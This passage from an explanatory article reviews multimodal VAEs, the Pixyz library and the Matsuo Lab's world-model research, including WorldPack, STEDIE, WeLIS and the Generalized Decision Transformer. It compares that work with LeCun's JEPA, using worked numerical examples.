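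One very precise expert can also dominate a product. If the image expert had a variance of 0.01, the mean would be above 1.9 with either caption. Suzuki and Matsuo warn that this may leave the less precise encoders badly trained. They object to mixtures because extra inputs never make the estimate sharper than the best single expert. Sutter and colleagues' MoPoE-VAE of 2021 is a compromise between the two. It forms a product for every subset of the modalities and averages the products, so the number of products doubles with each new modality.

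### The 2022 survey

Suzuki and Matsuo divide multimodal generative models into coordinated and joint models. A coordinated model has a separate encoder and latent variable for each modality and is trained to make them agree, either by penalizing the distance between the inferred distributions or by requiring the latent variable from one modality to generate the other. A coordinated model can translate between modalities, but only a joint model, such as the JMVAE, can combine a photograph and a caption into one estimate.

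Much of the work on joint models handles missing inputs by adding encoders or combining experts. Some of it deals with training sets in which many examples lack a modality. Other models handle information that only one modality contains. For example, a photograph may show wood grain that the caption doesn't mention, so the grain doesn't belong in the shared latent variable z. These models give each modality its own latent variable as well as the shared one, but it is difficult to train them to put each piece of information in the right variable.

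In their survey's list of open problems, Suzuki and Matsuo noted that most studies used only two modalities, or at most three, although an older probabilistic model without deep networks had combined vision, touch, sound and words on a robot. Training everything at once gets harder as the number of modalities grows, so they suggested training modules separately and letting them exchange inferences, as in the Neuro-SERKET framework. They also noted that many world models took only images as input.

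A few robotics researchers had tried joint VAEs. One group trained a model on five modalities from iCub, a humanoid robot, as it interacted with a piano keyboard. But roboticists rarely used the latest methods, and collecting enough data from every environment a robot might enter was impractical.

### Published limits

Multimodal VAEs have more information to learn from than ordinary VAEs, yet they tend to generate worse images. In *On the Limitations of Multimodal VAEs*, Daunhawer, Sutter and colleagues (2021) attributed much of this gap to the use of mixtures. During training, a mixture model infers z from only some of the modalities and then reconstructs all of them. If z is inferred from a caption alone, it lacks visual details the caption doesn't mention, such as the grain of wood, so the decoder learns to produce an average of the possible images.

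They proved that this has an unavoidable cost. For two modalities with equal weights, the ELBO stays below the true average log-likelihood by at least

```
Δ = ½ H(w|x) + ½ H(x|w)
```

H(x|w) is the conditional entropy, the information in the image that the words don't determine. Bigger networks and longer training don't reduce Δ, because it depends only on the data and the weights. For MNIST, H(w|x) is close to zero, since the digit is nearly always clear from the image. The conditional VAE's score of −83.80 suggests that H(x|w) is at most about 84, so a mixture model could lose up to 42 on images that an ordinary VAE scores at −87.

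The theorem covers the MMVAE, the MoPoE-VAE and a product model trained on all modalities together. For the product model, Δ is zero because the encoder always receives every modality during training. The JMVAE's joint encoder does too, so by the same reasoning it has no such loss.

Daunhawer and colleagues then trained more than 400 models on three datasets. Each PolyMNIST example has five modalities, all synthetic images of the same digit, and they made a harder version with smaller digits in random positions. The third dataset pairs photographs of birds with captions. They measured image quality by Fréchet inception distance, where lower is better. The best mixture models were more than 60 points worse than ordinary VAEs on both digit datasets and about 30 points worse on the birds. On the digits, the gap grew as they added modalities. A product model matched the ordinary VAE's quality,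 but on PolyMNIST its generated digits agreed with the inputs less often than the mixture models' did.

When the researchers moved the digits around, none of the multimodal models they tested could generate the right digit from the other images, and most outputs contained no digit at all. On the birds, no model generated pictures that were both good and faithful to the caption. This is a serious problem for using these models on robots, since a real glass can be anywhere on the table. The researchers suggested giving each decoder some information from its own modality, or no longer requiring exact reconstruction of missing data. They did not test models with modality-specific latents, which had seemed better in earlier work.

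*Learning Multimodal Energy-Based Model with Multimodal Variational Auto-Encoder via MCMC Revision* (2026) combines a multimodal VAE with an energy-based model, a network that scores how plausible data are, and reports better reconstruction and coherence than earlier multimodal VAEs. The model still handles a missing modality in the usual way, by inferring the shared latent from the available modalities and decoding the missing one from it.

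*PRA-PoE* (2026) applies the product formula to diagnosing Alzheimer's disease when some of a patient's data are missing. The method fills in the missing features and keeps the expert for them, which learns a larger variance. In the glass example, a filled-in caption with a variance of 10 would add only 0.1 to the precision and barely move the mean. *Tackling Multimodal Learning Challenges with Mixture-of-Expert* (2026) describes another approach, in which a network uses different subnetworks, also called experts, depending on which modalities are present.

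### Pixyz

These models combine similar parts in different arrangements, but researchers usually wrote the code for each model in their own way, which made the code hard to read and reuse. Suzuki, Kaneko and Matsuo (2021) presented *Pixyz*, a Python library meant to fix this. It runs on PyTorch, a widely used deep learning toolkit.

Probabilistic programming languages already existed as general tools. The user writes a program for how the data might have arisen, and the software infers the unobserved quantities. Pyro, which also runs on PyTorch, can include neural networks in such programs. But researchers rarely used these languages for deep generative models, and Suzuki and colleagues suggested two reasons. A Pyro model draws its variables one after another, so to find the joint probability of particular values, the user has to fix them, run the program, record each step and add up the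 log probabilities. Many of the languages also offer little freedom to change the objective, which is a problem for methods such as JMVAE-kl that add a term to it.

Pixyz separates these tasks. The user puts each neural network inside a probability distribution, and the rest of the code deals only with the distribution. Distributions can be multiplied, so `p * prior` is the joint distribution p(x,z), with the same commands for sampling and for calculating probabilities as its parts. Loss terms are objects that the user can add and subtract, and a separate layer does the training. Once the encoder and decoder networks exist, a VAE takes a few lines, adapted here from the documentation of Pixyz:

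```python
p = Decoder()      # p(x|z): a network inside a Bernoulli distribution
q = Encoder()      # q(z|x): a network inside a normal distribution
prior = Normal(loc=0., scale=1., var=["z"], features_shape=[64])

loss = (KullbackLeibler(q, prior) - E(q, LogProb(p))).mean()

model = Model(loss, distributions=[p, q], optimizer=Adam)
model.train({"x": images})
```

The `loss` line matches the negative ELBO almost symbol for symbol, and it stays the same if the user changes the network inside `Decoder`. For JMVAE-kl, the encoder would take both x and w, the reconstruction term would gain a second decoder, and the penalty would add one expression, `alpha * (KullbackLeibler(q, q_x) + KullbackLeibler(q, q_w))`. The claim that Pixyz is easier to use rests on a comparison of code samples with Pyro's. The Pixyz samples are shorter and closer to the equations, but the comparison does not test whether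 programmers find the library easier to use.

An ELBO uses the encoder's output twice, in the reconstruction term and in the divergence. Simple code runs the network both times, while Pixyz stores the first result and reuses it. Suzuki and colleagues timed a VAE on MNIST and a deep Markov model, which extends the VAE to sequences, on a polyphonic music dataset. They used a computer with two Intel Xeon Gold 5218R processors and an NVIDIA TITAN RTX graphics card. The table gives the range of average times per training step over four network sizes for each model. The Pixyz figures are for its fastest version, which stores results and estimates the divergence by sampling.

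| Milliseconds per step | PyTorch alone | Pyro | Pixyz |
|---|---|---|---|
| VAE | 6.4–6.6 | 12.0–12.6 | 9.3–9.7 |
| Deep Markov model | not timed | 578–663 | 473–493 |

For the VAE, Pixyz took 20–26% less time than Pyro but at least 40% more than plain PyTorch. Suzuki and colleagues attribute this saving over Pyro to calculating the divergence exactly and storing results, but in their timings the sampled version saved 20–26% and the exact version about 17–20%. For the deep Markov model, the times varied by 60 to 100 milliseconds around their averages, and without stored results the exact version was slower than Pyro at two of the four sizes. Suzuki and colleagues cautioned against ranking the libraries by speed, since Pyro does more, including inferring distributions over a network's parameters.

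Pixyz can express world models, and its developers used it to implement Dreamer, which learns behaviour inside a learned model of its environment. But Pixyz doesn't support many of the models researchers now use to generate images and text. It can draw each variable only once, in order, so it doesn't support diffusion, score-based or energy-based models, which refine a sample over many steps. It also doesn't support autoregressive models, which generate data piece by piece, as language models do.

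Development of Pixyz has largely stopped. Its latest release, version 0.3.3, dates from 14 December 2021, according to Safety CLI, a database of software vulnerabilities. ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of open-source software, lists a change to the code on 29 July 2024, but its data come from November 2024 and would miss anything later. pepy.tech's *pixyz* page lists 54,614 downloads in total and 330 in the most recent 30 days, including automated ones. In the latest quarter, only 22% of downloads were of the current version, and 68 downloads were of the first release. People choosing a library would seldom pick its oldest version, so much of this traffic is probably automated copying.

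## The lab's models of scenes, actions and robots

The multimodal VAEs compress a whole observation into shared latent variables, which may be enough for a table with one glass on it. If the table also holds a jug and a plate, those variables mix the properties of all three objects, and a model trained on glasses beside plates may fail when a glass is beside a jug. An object-centric model gives each object its own latent variables, so it can reuse what it has learned about glasses in new arrangements.

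### Objects and their arrangement

In *Interaction-Based Disentanglement of Entities for Object-Centric World Models*, Nakano, Suzuki and Matsuo (2023) present STEDIE, a model that learns without labels to separate the latent variables for properties that matter when objects interact, such as position, from those for properties that don't, such as colour. Pushing a glass changes its position but not its colour, so the model only has to predict the position. A 2022 conference abstract by the same three researchers describes what looks like an earlier version, which separates features that change over time from features that stay constant.

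Suzuki (2023) reported in *Perspectives on World Models and Predictive Coding in Cognitive Robotics* that the model could change an object's colour without moving it. In a planning test, the model received a picture of the goal, planned moves inside the world model and then carried them out in the actual environment. It outperformed OP3, an earlier object-centric model, when there were more objects, and OP3's long predictions went wrong partway through. Separating an object's colour from its position probably suits simple scenes best. In a kitchen, a pan's colour may be the best clue to its weight, and so to how far a push will move it.

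Later researchers outside the lab have moved from planning to learning behaviour. *SOLD* (2024) predicts how actions affect individual objects and uses the predictions for reinforcement learning directly from images. *Learning Interactive World Model for Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also represents object interactions. One policy chooses the next interaction and another carries it out. On simulated robot tasks, this method needed less experience than the world models it was compared with.

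Separate latent variables don't specify how objects fit together. Suppose a table has ten places and a model puts five objects on it, choosing each place independently. At least two objects will land in the same place about 70% of the time. Kobayashi, Suzuki and Matsuo (2023), in *Learning global spatial information for multi-view object-centric models*, therefore added a global latent variable, z_g, for the arrangement of the whole scene. Their model, WeLIS, generates an image x from camera viewpoint v like this:

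```
p(x|v) = ∫∫ p(x | z_1…z_K, v) p(z_1…z_K | z_g) p(z_g) dz dz_g
```

The model samples an arrangement z_g, then K objects that fit it, and then the view from viewpoint v. To infer z_g from photographs, it combines one expert per view using the MVAE's product formula. Another network proposes the objects, and the model refines them in five steps by checking how well they reproduce the photographs. When the model generates a scene, it has no photographs to check against, so a Transformer learns to approximate the refined result directly.

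They tested WeLIS on three simulated datasets, two of objects and one of a robot arm, all at 64 by 64 pixels. It predicted unseen views and outlined objects better than the earlier model MulMON when few views were available. The scenes it invented were also better on all three datasets, and small changes to z_g replaced the objects while leaving the layout much the same. On the simpler object dataset, z_g was the most useful variable for counting objects.

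Training often failed without an extra component that lets z_g have a more complicated distribution. WeLIS also does not model transitions over time, and the researchers fixed the viewpoints in advance, although they eventually wanted agents to choose them. The lab has since returned to that question with E3VS-Bench, a 2026 benchmark for active perception in three-dimensional scenes, which Matsuo Lab lists among its conference papers.

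### Remembering a place

A robot that leaves the kitchen and comes back needs to remember what it saw there. Many video world models generate the next frame from a limited number of recent ones. Once the robot has spent enough time in the hallway, those frames show only the hallway, and the model may generate a kitchen with a different table when the robot returns. Keeping every frame would solve this but require a lot of computation.

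Oshima, Iwasawa and colleagues (2025), in *WorldPack*, kept more frames by storing most of them in less detail. An image VAE first compresses each frame. A diffusion model then generates the next compressed frame from the stored ones and the action. The system ranks the old frames with a score:

```
score = overlap − 0.2 × age
```

Overlap is the share of the space now in view that the old frame also covered, and age runs from 0 for the latest frame to 1 for the first. A kitchen frame from the start of the trip with an overlap of 0.9 scores 0.7, while a hallway frame from a moment ago with an overlap of 0.1 scores about 0.1. The two highest-scoring frames keep full detail, the next four each get a quarter of a full frame's space, and the next 16 each get a sixteenth. The 22 frames therefore fit in the space of four full frames (2 + 4/4 + 16/16 = 4).

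The main test was LoopNav, a set of Minecraft routes that return to their starting point. The researchers compared the generated frames with the real ones using LPIPS, a measure of visual difference, so lower is better. On the shortest out-and-back routes, WorldPack scored 0.50, while the best of four earlier models scored 0.64 with 32 frames of context. Most of this lead did not come from the new memory, since the researchers' own baseline, which saw only the latest four frames, scored 0.53.

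The memory helps more on longer routes. On DreamSim, another measure of visual difference, it improved the score from 0.31 to 0.27 on the shortest out-and-back routes and from 0.52 to 0.35 on the longest. The two parts of the method work better together than alone. On a measure of video quality where lower is better, the baseline scored 1,847 on the shortest routes. Packing more recent frames gave 1,683, choosing four frames by overlap gave 1,694, and doing both gave 1,510. WorldPack also beat the baseline on RECON, a dataset of real-world navigation, with a DreamSim score of 0.17 against 0.25.

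The lab's announcement that a journal had accepted the paper in 2026, University of Tokyo's *TMLRに当研究室の論文が採録* ("TMLR accepts a paper from our laboratory"), reports "only 16% additional inference time". This figure excludes the time needed to rank the frames, which was 0.10 seconds for 400 candidates and 0.26 seconds for 1,600, compared with 0.30 seconds for a single step of the diffusion model.

Oshima and colleagues warn that ranking by overlap may work poorly when objects block the view, since two cameras can point at the same space with a wall between them. It also requires the camera's position, which a real robot has to estimate. The ranking can also favor outdated views. If somebody moves the glass while the robot is away, an old frame with complete overlap scores 0.8, while a recent one with an overlap of 0.7 scores less, so the old frame gets priority. LoopNav is a poor test of this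 problem because it rewards a model for reproducing places as they were. The researchers left planning with the model to future work.

### Choosing actions from a desired outcome

The University of Tokyo's list of the lab's publications files another paper under "World Model", though its method doesn't predict the world. Furuta, Matsuo and Gu (2021), in *Generalized Decision Transformer for Offline Hindsight Information Matching*, built on the Decision Transformer, which learns to choose actions from recorded behaviour. The two approaches answer different questions:

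```
world model:           p(next state | state, action)
Decision Transformer:  p(action | state, desired outcome)
```

The training relies on hindsight. A push that moved the glass 9 cm may have been a failed attempt at 20 cm, but it still shows how to move the glass 9 cm. The original Decision Transformer describes the outcome by the total reward still to come. Furuta and colleagues showed that almost any summary of the future would work, and that several earlier methods differed mainly in the summary they used.

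They proposed two new versions of the Decision Transformer. The Categorical Decision Transformer takes a histogram instead of a total, which distinguishes running steadily at a speed of 1.5 from standing still half the time and running at 3 for the rest, although the average speed is the same. The Bi-directional Decision Transformer has a second Transformer that reads an example of the desired behaviour backwards and learns its own summary of that example.

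They tested these methods on simulated running bodies, measuring the distance between the requested and actual distributions of speed. In one test, they trained on 28 target speeds for a two-legged "cheetah" and held out three others. The average distance on those three was 0.14 for the categorical version, 0.16 for Meta-BC, which imitates an example trajectory, and 0.86 for the original Decision Transformer. The gap between the categorical version and the original was smaller across three kinds of body in standard datasets, where the categorical version averaged 0.35 and the original 0.39. The original was slightly better on one of the three.

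Predicting actions is convenient because the robot doesn't have to search through possible plans. But the method can't predict what a given push would do, as a world model can, or determine whether the requested outcome is possible.

A model that generates actions to match a requested outcome can also choose badly when luck affects the outcome. Suppose the records contain 90 gentle pushes, of which 20% got the glass to the target, and ten hard pushes, of which 80% did. Gentle pushes then account for 18 of the 26 successes. A model that has learned these frequencies perfectly will respond to a request for success with a gentle push 69% of the time, although a hard push is four times as likely to work. A world model with the same data would compare the two success rates and choose the hard push. The simulated bodies in these experiments follow deterministic physics, so the tests provide little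 evidence about this problem.

### Adapting to new surroundings and joining modules

Both kinds of model can fail when the surroundings change. Iwasawa and Matsuo's test-time classifier adjustment (T3A), from 2021, addresses a simpler version of this problem, in which an image classifier has to label pictures unlike those it was trained on. For instance, a network trained on bright photographs might have to recognise glasses in a dim kitchen.

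T3A changes only the network's last layer, which compares an image's features with a typical set of features for each class. As unlabelled images arrive, the existing classifier predicts their classes. T3A keeps the most confident predictions, averages those images' features with the original typical features for the predicted class, and classifies by the new averages. After a few dozen confident predictions in dim light, for example, the average for "glass" is closer to the features of a dimly lit glass. T3A requires no retraining and can keep adjusting with every image.

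The researchers tested T3A on standard datasets in which a classifier trains on some kinds of images, such as photographs and cartoons, and then labels another kind, such as sketches. If T3A's first confident guesses are wrong, its averages drift in the wrong direction. T3A is a representation learning method, not a world model, because it doesn't predict future images or the effects of actions. But world models lack its quick updating. Suzuki's talk listed this among the open problems, because robots usually store their experience and train on it later instead of updating the model as they go.

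Neuro-SERKET, which Suzuki helped Taniguchi's group develop, shows how separate models could share what they learn from different senses. In a digit experiment Taniguchi presented in 2020, a VAE compressed the images and a second module clustered them. A speech recogniser produced candidate words from speech recordings, and a fourth module learned which words went with which clusters.

The modules pass probabilities to one another. The Japanese words for one and seven, "ichi" and "shichi", sound alike, so a recogniser might give each a probability of 0.5. If the image makes "one" nine times as likely as "seven", multiplying the two sources of evidence gives "ichi" a probability of 0.9. The recogniser can then learn from that result, and the clusters can learn from the words in the same way. This exchange, which was missing when the modules were simply connected, made both far more accurate.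 However, the system had a small vocabulary of ten digits and no body to control.

### World models on real robots

By early 2023, many applications of world models in robotics still stayed in simulation or used a model trained in advance, according to *World Models and Predictive Coding for Cognitive and Developmental Robotics* (Taniguchi, Murata and colleagues, 2023), a survey co-written by Suzuki but not Matsuo. The survey describes two successes on real robots. Okumura and colleagues used a model with built-in Newtonian structure to insert a plug precisely into a socket, and Wu and colleagues used Dreamer to train robots from their own experience. Each result covered a single task in a single environment.

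Much of the survey connects this work to neuroscience. In predictive coding, the brain constantly predicts its input and corrects itself when it is wrong. Under the related free-energy principle, the brain minimises variational free energy, which is the ELBO with its sign reversed. A VAE-based world model therefore has the same objective as the brain does in this theory, though that doesn't show that the brain works this way.

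Active inference also gives a robot a reason to explore, because it credits a plan both for leading to preferred observations and for reducing uncertainty. Suppose a robot thinks a glass is equally likely to be full or empty. Looking inside would remove that uncertainty and earn a credit of log 2, or about 0.69, even though it wouldn't move the glass any closer to its target. Ordinary reward-seeking gives no such credit for looking.

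Taniguchi and colleagues think the hardest question is what the latent variables should contain. They want compact variables that separate objects, capture relations between them and make the effects of actions easy to predict. They also list two conflicting goals: the variables should carry enough information about reward for learning, but they should be reusable for tasks with different rewards. For example, a model trained on pushing glasses gently may discard their colour, which a robot would need if its owner later asked for the blue one.

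The lab's robot team, TRAIL, has worked on real household tasks with Toyota's Human Support Robot. Its tidying system won second prize in the Partner Robot Challenge of the World Robot Challenge 2020, held in September 2021. Tatsuya Matsushima and colleagues described a system that used data-driven methods to recognise and handle objects and plan movements. The prize is good evidence that the team could make learned components work in a messy room, but it isn't evidence for learned world models, since the main parts of the system did not predict future observations.

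The titles of the lab's robotics papers for the 2026 IROS conference don't mention world models either. One paper is on imitation with a vision-language model, another is on estimating mass, and a third, which Matsushima co-wrote, is on learning to insert parts by touch from a few examples.

### LeCun's objection to predicting images

Yann LeCun argues that models like the lab's aim at the wrong target. In a 2022 position paper, he wrote that much of what a camera sees is both unpredictable and irrelevant, so a model that has to generate it wastes effort on it. His alternative, the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), uses an encoder E to turn each image into an abstract representation and predicts only that:

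```
error = distance( predictor(E(x_t), a_t), E(x_{t+1}) )
```

A small calculation shows why this could matter. If the glass covers 8 by 8 pixels of a 64-by-64 colour image, drawing it in the wrong place makes two patches wrong, or 384 colour values. With a decoder that models each value as a bell curve with a variance of 1, an error of 0.5 in each of them adds ½ × 0.5² × 384, or 48, to the loss. Reflections flickering across half the image would add about 31, nearly two-thirds as much, if the decoder got each of those 6,144 values wrong by 0.1, although the reflections don't affect where the glass will go.

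The ELBO's divergence term partly addresses this problem. If describing the reflections adds more than 31 to the divergence, leaving them out gives a higher ELBO. The term therefore limits irrelevant detail, but the penalty depends on how much information the detail takes to describe, not on whether a robot needs it.

JEPA's prediction error falls to zero if the encoder gives every image the same representation, so the designer needs a way to prevent this collapse. Reconstruction avoids the problem because a VAE that ignored the image would reconstruct it badly. A generative model also produces pictures that people can check and other systems can train on.

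The experimental evidence partly supports LeCun. Taniguchi and colleagues report that Dreaming, a version of Dreamer, did better on tasks with hard-to-reconstruct images when it learned to tell matching observations from mismatched ones instead of reconstructing them. But they also note that one can interpret this kind of learning as generative, so the two sides are closer than they seem. WorldPack also falls between them, since it predicts compressed frames instead of pixels, but its VAE learned that compression by reconstructing images.

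The best-known real-robot result for LeCun's approach is V-JEPA 2, which Meta released in 2025 while he was its chief AI scientist. Meta trained the model on more than a million hours of video and then on less than 62 hours of robot recordings. It could plan how to pick up and place objects with robot arms in two laboratories absent from its training data. This goes beyond the single-environment results in the survey and beyond what the lab has shown with a learned world model. It doesn't establish whether the improvement came from the target of prediction or the amount of video.

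Bae (2026) writes in *Beyond Video World Models* that people now mostly associate the term "world model" with systems such as Google DeepMind's Genie family, which generate videos or playable environments that respond to actions.

The lab works at a much smaller scale. Genie 3, from August 2025, generated 1280-by-720-pixel worlds at 24 frames a second and kept them consistent for a few minutes. WorldPack's 224-by-224-pixel frames have about one-eighteenth as many pixels, and its longest reported tests ran for 301 frames, or less than 13 seconds at Genie 3's speed. WorldPack introduces a way of organising memory, which the researchers tested against baselines of the same size. They have not shown whether it would still help in a model as large as Genie 3.
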